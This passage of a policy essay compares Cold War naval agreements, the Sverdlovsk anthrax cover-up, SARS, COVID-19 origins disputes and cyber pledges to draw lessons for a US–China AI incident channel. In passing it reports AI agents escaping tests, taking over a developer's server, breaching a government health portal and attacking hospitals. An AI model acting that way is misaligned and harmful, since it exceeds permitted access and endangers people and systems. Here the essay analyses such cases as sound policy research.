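On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. Officers did not discuss the collision under the agreement until that September, in Guam, and did so again in Beijing in December. Griffiths concludes that the agreement seems to have done nothing to prevent the collision or resolve the dispute.

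Elmgren and Koh list four crises in which the phone lines between the two countries also failed.

| Crisis | Line | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Washington–Beijing hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| 2001: the collision near Hainan | Washington–Beijing hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Defence Telephone Link | China left it dormant and cancelled related military talks |
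| 2023: a Chinese balloon crosses the United States | Defence Telephone Link | China left it dormant |

Accounts of 2022 differ slightly. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says that Beijing suspended the hotline. Elmgren and Koh say that Beijing never formally suspended the defence line but cancelled so many related talks that the line became unusable.

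The defence line would be slow even if both sides wanted to use it, because a call requires 48 hours' notice, about as long as the entire attack on Hugging Face lasted.

### Whether routine use keeps a line open

These failures support the view that crisis channels fail when governments most need them. A call between leaders or ministers is a political event, and refusing one is an easy way to show anger, so the angrier a government is, the less likely it is to answer. Staff at the risk reduction centres, by contrast, send notices that their governments have approved in advance, so no senior official has to decide whether to take a call.

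Elmgren and Koh want an AI channel to carry regular messages even when there is no emergency. The Soviet cases support their view, since the naval reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and the centres' line stayed open after the invasion of Ukraine. According to a review of Winkler's history of the sea agreement, which was published by the US Air Force's Air University, navies sometimes cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it.

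The maritime talks with China are evidence against this view, because Beijing suspended them in August 2022 even though they had been routine for 24 years. Governments may also keep up routines mainly in relationships they have already decided to protect, in which case regular use is more a result of a healthy channel than a cause of it.

Another explanation comes from Pedrozo's case against a sea agreement with China. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their navies to sail freely near foreign coasts, so both gained from making close encounters safer. China wants American surveillance off its coast to stop. Safer encounters would make the patrols easier to continue, so Beijing may see some advantage in keeping encounters risky. Pedrozo also notes that most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not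 have covered. An AI agreement that left out private companies would have a similar gap.

AI incidents look more like the Soviet case than the Chinese one, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains when an agent escapes from a test and attacks a hospital, whichever country built the agent. But if Chinese officials came to see American testing as a threat, as they see American patrols, they might be less interested in making that testing safer.

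Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe China's government as unused to routine messages that senior officials do not constantly supervise. But China and Russia have had an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, and since the 1990s they have exchanged military information about their border under agreements with three Central Asian states. The difficulty therefore seems to lie at least partly in Beijing's relationship with Washington, not only in how its bureaucracy works.

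The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart in November 2024. The working-level talks evidently continued after his refusal. They also continued in 2025 after months of trade tension, although the Chinese navy criticised American naval operations in its public statement that November, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

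The US and Chinese militaries were in frequent contact by late 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a maritime meeting in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and a separate session on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3. These contacts all took place while relations were improving, so they provide little evidence of what would happen in the next dispute over Taiwan.

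Regular use seems to help a technical line stay open through ordinary disputes and reopen after serious ones, but it does not stop a government from closing the line as punishment. That supports Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian hosts. An AI channel would probably also last longer if its staff could answer simple questions without asking a minister.

### What publicity did

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly admitted their accidents and mistakes to each other in private. Smith says the sea agreement was negotiated quickly partly because the naval staffs kept it away from political attention. Messages between the risk reduction centres are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. In 2001, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright praised the American centre for producing no "earth-shattering headlines", according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear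 Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

Privacy made it easier to concede points. Before the first annual naval review in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers not to brag or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. At the 1984 review, an American admiral found the Soviets very open about how their ships had behaved after the airliner was shot down. Soviet officers would have found it much harder to be so open in front of reporters while their government was still defending the attack.

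This record probably makes private diplomacy look more successful than it was. Much of it comes from officers and officials who took part and were proud of the results, and private exchanges that failed are less likely to become public.

Publicity also helped at times. The 1967 collisions became a public quarrel, and Ford's talk of using weapons showed both governments how a minor collision could lead to a battle. McNaughton's speech made the idea of coded locks available to Soviet engineers. Publicity didn't prevent later settlements either. Both governments made angry public statements about the Black Sea bumping before their admirals resolved the dispute.

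In most of these cases the incident was public, but the rivals held their frank discussions of who had done what in private. In 2026, American AI companies explained much of this in blog posts, before Chinese officials had an American counterpart responsible for answering their questions.

Complete secrecy would do more harm with AI than it did at sea. An admiral who accepted a complaint could order every captain in the fleet to act differently, but no one can give such an order to all AI developers, so they have to learn from public accounts like the one that prompted Anthropic's search. Developers could still publicly describe the fault and its fix while their governments compared the more sensitive evidence in private, as the navies did with their logs of close encounters.

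## Biological and cyber incidents, where disclosure often bred suspicion

Disease outbreaks and computer intrusions are harder for rivals to discuss than naval collisions, because one side usually holds most of the evidence and the same laboratory or code can serve defence or attack. The American and Soviet navies could discuss a collision frankly because both crews had seen it happen and neither was hiding a forbidden weapon.

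### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military biology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 66 people died over the next six weeks.

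Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. The meat story was believable because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock, and sheep were dying in villages south of the city. Local newspapers warned people about uninspected meat, and officials at road checkpoints seized and burned it.

A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany first reported an accident that October. In early 1980 the US government publicly raised the possibility of a lethal biological agent. The Soviet news agency Tass called the charge part of a plan to spur the arms race (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The Reagan administration later made the outbreak its main evidence that Moscow was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

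Some independent scientists doubted the American account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States in 1988. In 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported their account. But he had never been to Sverdlovsk, and the doctors' evidence came from the government under suspicion. After Russia let his team into the city in 1992, he came to the opposite conclusion.

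Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used family interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. They mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Five of the sixty lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on April 2. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of April 2 but seldom during the rest of the month. Together these facts identified Compound 19 as the source and April 2 as the day of the release.

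The study could not establish what the laboratory had been doing. About 2% of the workers in a pipe shop 2.8 kilometres downwind had died, and the team used that figure to estimate the size of the release. The estimates ranged from a few milligrams of spores to nearly a gram, depending on how much people were assumed to differ in their susceptibility to anthrax. American intelligence analysts thought the release had been in the kilograms. A gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows, while several kilograms would have pointed to weapons production. Scientists who agreed on where the accident had happened could therefore still disagree about whether the laboratory's work was legal.

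### The late admission and the hidden programme

Soviet leaders had a chance to be more open before the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological institute, defected to Britain and described a vast secret weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal papers from the following months. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

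The programme had made it nearly impossible to admit the accident, because a truthful account of Sverdlovsk would have led to questions about what the laboratory was for. Chernobyl was a lawful power station, so Soviet scientists could explain within four months what had gone wrong there, although they left out a design flaw.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and said so publicly that May. According to The Washington Post's *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992), Yeltsin had believed that the military was closing its laboratories in the city, but they had moved elsewhere and kept working. His admission therefore confirmed the original deception and revealed a second one about the laboratories, which gave Western governments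 reason to trust Yeltsin more but the Russian military less.

That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit biological sites. Russia promised access to any non-military site at any time, subject to commercial secrecy. A British minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. At three, they found signs of past weapons work, including chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. They never got into the military laboratories, the sites that worried them most.

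Russia insisted on return visits, and its inspectors went to two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Visits could also produce new accusations. Soviet inspectors had toured American weapons sites in December 1991, seen derelict equipment from a programme that ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their old programmes, but Russia's account in return was far from complete. The process faded out after Washington left an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister unanswered.

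The hidden programme probably did more damage than the delay in admitting the accident. If the cover story had been the main problem, Yeltsin's admission should have resolved much of the dispute, but the argument moved on to the military sites. The delay still did harm, because after 13 years of false explanations, inspectors had little reason to believe what Russian officials told them about a locked room. In 1998 a Russian general was again denying that the outbreak came from the base.

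Disclosure of an AI accident depends largely on whether the state can acknowledge the work involved or has to hide it. OpenAI could admit that its hacking tests went wrong because such tests are legal and its competitors run them too. If an agent escaped from a secret military programme to attack foreign power grids, the government responsible would have Yazov's reason to say nothing. An incident channel is therefore most likely to fail in the cases that rivals fear most.

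Pfizer's experience is also a warning for plans to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. The visits probably did not harm its business, but they alarmed the American drug industry. In 2001, the United States rejected an inspection system for the whole treaty, partly because of that alarm. AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect, some of military value.

### SARS and the rules of 2005

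When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the government was slow to report it, but nobody suspected a weapons programme. The health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) about it on February 11, 2003, when it knew of 300 cases and five deaths. ProMED-mail, a non-governmental disease-reporting network, had carried the news a day earlier. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, and the disease reached 29 countries, as *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* recounts. More than 900 people died. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* attributes the delay to the Chinese government's fear of political and economic consequences.

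The embarrassment led to reform. In 2004 China set up an online system that let local hospitals report suspected cases directly to national health authorities, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*. WHO's member states had been revising their shared health regulations, and *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* credits SARS with pushing them to adopt the new version in May 2005.

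The International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 hours to notify WHO if it might be an international emergency. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* adds that a government must also reply within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify a report. WHO can therefore ask about a rumour before the government has announced anything. The US–China AI channel had no public equivalent of these deadlines by mid-November 2026.

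SARS is one of the better examples of a concealed incident leading to stronger cooperation. The harm had crossed borders, most states could imagine being the next victim, and China could admit to slow reporting without admitting to a crime. It could also speed up reporting by using computers and sending hospitals new instructions.

### COVID-19 under the same rules

China reported COVID-19 much faster. It notified WHO on January 3, 2020, when there were 27 known cases and no deaths, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. WHO said at the time that it was satisfied with how quickly China shared information. Yet more than six years later, governments were still arguing about how the pandemic began.

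Their argument is mostly about evidence from the first weeks. International experts investigated in China alongside Chinese colleagues in January and February 2021, a year after the outbreak. WHO then set up a panel of 27 independent experts. It asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. WHO (2025) says China had provided none of this when the panel published its report.

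The panel nevertheless concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source. The scientists interviewed in NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) are more confident of this, because the earliest known cases clustered around one market where traders sold live wild animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from that market. According to the Saudi Gazette, the panel's chair said that without the Chinese data, a laboratory accident could be "neither confirmed nor excluded". Twenty-three of the panel's original members repeated in *COVID's origins* (Nature, February 2026) that nobody could be certain without more information.

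The Chinese and US governments have both made it harder to investigate the origins of COVID-19. China's health commission rejected part of the WHO panel's 2025 report and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory accident as the true origin. WHO asked Washington for any intelligence it had, but had received nothing by the time the United States left the organisation in January 2026, according to Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel*. In June 2026 the US intelligence director's office published documents blaming American-funded research in Wuhan, although earlier agency assessments had been divided, Al Jazeera reports.

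| | Sverdlovsk | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official word abroad | A false account, in 1980 | About three months after the first case | January 3, 2020, with 27 known cases |
| Outsiders investigate the cause on site | 1992 | April 2003 | Early 2021, with Chinese colleagues |
| Main accusation | Breaking a weapons treaty | Reporting too slowly | Causing the pandemic through a laboratory accident |
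| Washington's relations with the accused | Worsening after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Fairly good | Already strained by a trade war |
| Result | Source established after 13 years of denial | Stronger rules | Origin still in dispute |

Access and blame seem more important than speed in explaining the difference between SARS and COVID-19, since China reported COVID-19 faster. After SARS, China had to answer for reporting late. After COVID-19, the United States accused it of starting a disaster that killed an estimated 20 million people. Admitting this would be ruinous if it were true, and even if it were false, China might gain little by opening its laboratories to a government that had already blamed it. Relations were also worse during COVID-19 and the death toll far higher, so two outbreaks are too few to show which difference mattered most.

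The 2005 rules were also better suited to giving warnings than to establishing causes. A government can meet all three deadlines without opening a laboratory or handing over samples. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* finds that the rules showed weaknesses in earlier emergencies too, above all the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The US–China AI channel could have the same limitation, because a prompt notice that an agent had escaped would not by itself convince the other side that nobody had sent the agent deliberately.

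The animals and patients in an outbreak are gone within weeks, but developers can keep the full record of an AI agent's run for years. OpenAI used such records in August to reconstruct the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Requiring developers to preserve their logs after an incident might prevent more disputes than shortening the deadline for the first notice.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

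In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the federal government's staff records, announced that intruders had broken into its systems. It later said the breach affected more than 21 million people, most of whom had gone through background checks. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, and Beijing denied involvement.

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial gain. Washington said it did not do this kind of hacking. The pledge did not cover the theft of the personnel records, because that was ordinary espionage, which both countries practise.

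Chinese hacking did seem to fall. The American security company FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that it linked to China between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

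But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep the numbers low. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public reports exposing Chinese hackers, and pressure from Washington. The US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage in May 2014. John Carlin, who had led the department's work on economic espionage, emphasised those charges in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The Obama administration was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

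Some of the fall may also have been in the number of attacks detected, rather than the number that took place. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, and a sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor thought the sample too small to show a trend. FireEye itself describes a group that replaced its tools after a public report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new tools were better at avoiding detection. Publishing an attacker's methods helps potential victims defend themselves, but it also helps the attacker see what to change.

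The US government was cautious about the figures. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that in June 2016 a senior official would not yet say China was fully complying, although follow-up talks had gone well. The pledge later broke down. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries, and American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so China had less to lose by breaking the pledge and Washington had less reason to keep quiet about it.

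Beijing angrily denied Washington's accusations, but the intrusions declined while Washington was making them, which suggests that accusations can do more than make rivals hostile. Washington also backed these accusations with threats. Accusations may work better against deliberate conduct, which a government can order its people to stop, than against accidents. A government that alleges an accident is seeking information from the other side, and that approach has produced very little in the COVID-19 dispute.

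Hypocrisy also weakens an accusation. In early 2013 Mandiant, a security company, traced years of data theft from companies to a Chinese military unit, and American officials confirmed its findings. Within months Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American spying, and Chinese state media used his documents to dismiss the complaints. If American officials accused a Chinese AI developer of recklessness, they could expect similar questions about OpenAI and Anthropic.

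### China's two-day rule for software flaws

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued a regulation on software vulnerabilities, flaws that an intruder can exploit. It took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Companies must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering it. They may not disclose it to foreign entities other than the company whose product has the flaw, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*.

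The danger comes before a fix is available. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" while the product's maker has had no chance to fix it. If the maker needs 30 days to issue a fix and a ministry learns of the flaw on day two, officials know for 28 days how to break into every system that runs the product. They could use that time to protect Chinese networks, attack foreign ones, or both.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that China uses reported flaws in attacks, but most of it is circumstantial. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concludes from a Microsoft report that China had probably begun to stockpile flaws, as critics had feared. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security uses submitted flaws for espionage. According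 to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, Cary and Del Rosso's research shows that information reported under the rule reaches state-sponsored hackers.

A leak from inside the Chinese security industry supports these accounts. Files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese security company, included a chat between employees about asking the police ministry for zero-days discovered at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one researcher concluded the contest was probably passing flaws to the ministry. The chat concerns a contest rather than the reporting rule, and most of the other accounts come from Western governments, companies and think tanks. Even so, a foreign company would be imprudent to assume that information it gives a Chinese ministry would be used only for defence.

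American agencies keep some flaws for themselves too. They weigh the value of secrecy against public safety in a process that Recorded Future says generally favours disclosure. But *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urges the United States to strengthen its own supply of flaws for offensive use. A Chinese company would have similar reasons to be careful about what it told Washington.

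### What to put in an AI incident notice

An AI incident can require all three kinds of message that caused trouble in these cases. The developer may have to admit an accident, the victim may suspect an attack, and a full explanation may reveal a flaw that thousands of other systems share. When OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own servers in early July 2026, OpenAI told the maker of the vulnerable software about the flaw the next day. Sending the same details to a rival government that day could have helped its hackers exploit the flaw elsewhere.

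A developer can disclose an accident without describing the software flaw involved. If its AI agent has entered a hospital's network, the developer can list the stolen passwords, which become useless once the hospital changes them, and say which server to disconnect. It can describe the flaw once the software's maker has released a patch. Until then, the hospital's engineers could not fully check the developer's account, and a suspicious government might mistake the omission for a cover-up. The notice should therefore say that details are missing and when they will follow.

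China's rule would also complicate warnings from Chinese developers to foreign victims. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American hospital through an unknown flaw, the developer might have to tell a Chinese ministry within two days but be barred from telling the hospital. The ministry could then pass on the warning, keep the flaw for its own use, or do both. Anthropic has also shared such information selectively, giving no Chinese organisation early access to Mythos.

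Accusations probably need a different channel from admissions. Elmgren and Koh would keep accusations out of the incident channel. The COVID-19 dispute supports that, since neither government has been willing to hand over evidence while the other was assigning blame. But a victim has to be able to ask whose agent is in its network. The health regulations allow this kind of question, since WHO can ask a government to verify a report without accusing it of anything, and the government has 24 hours to answer.
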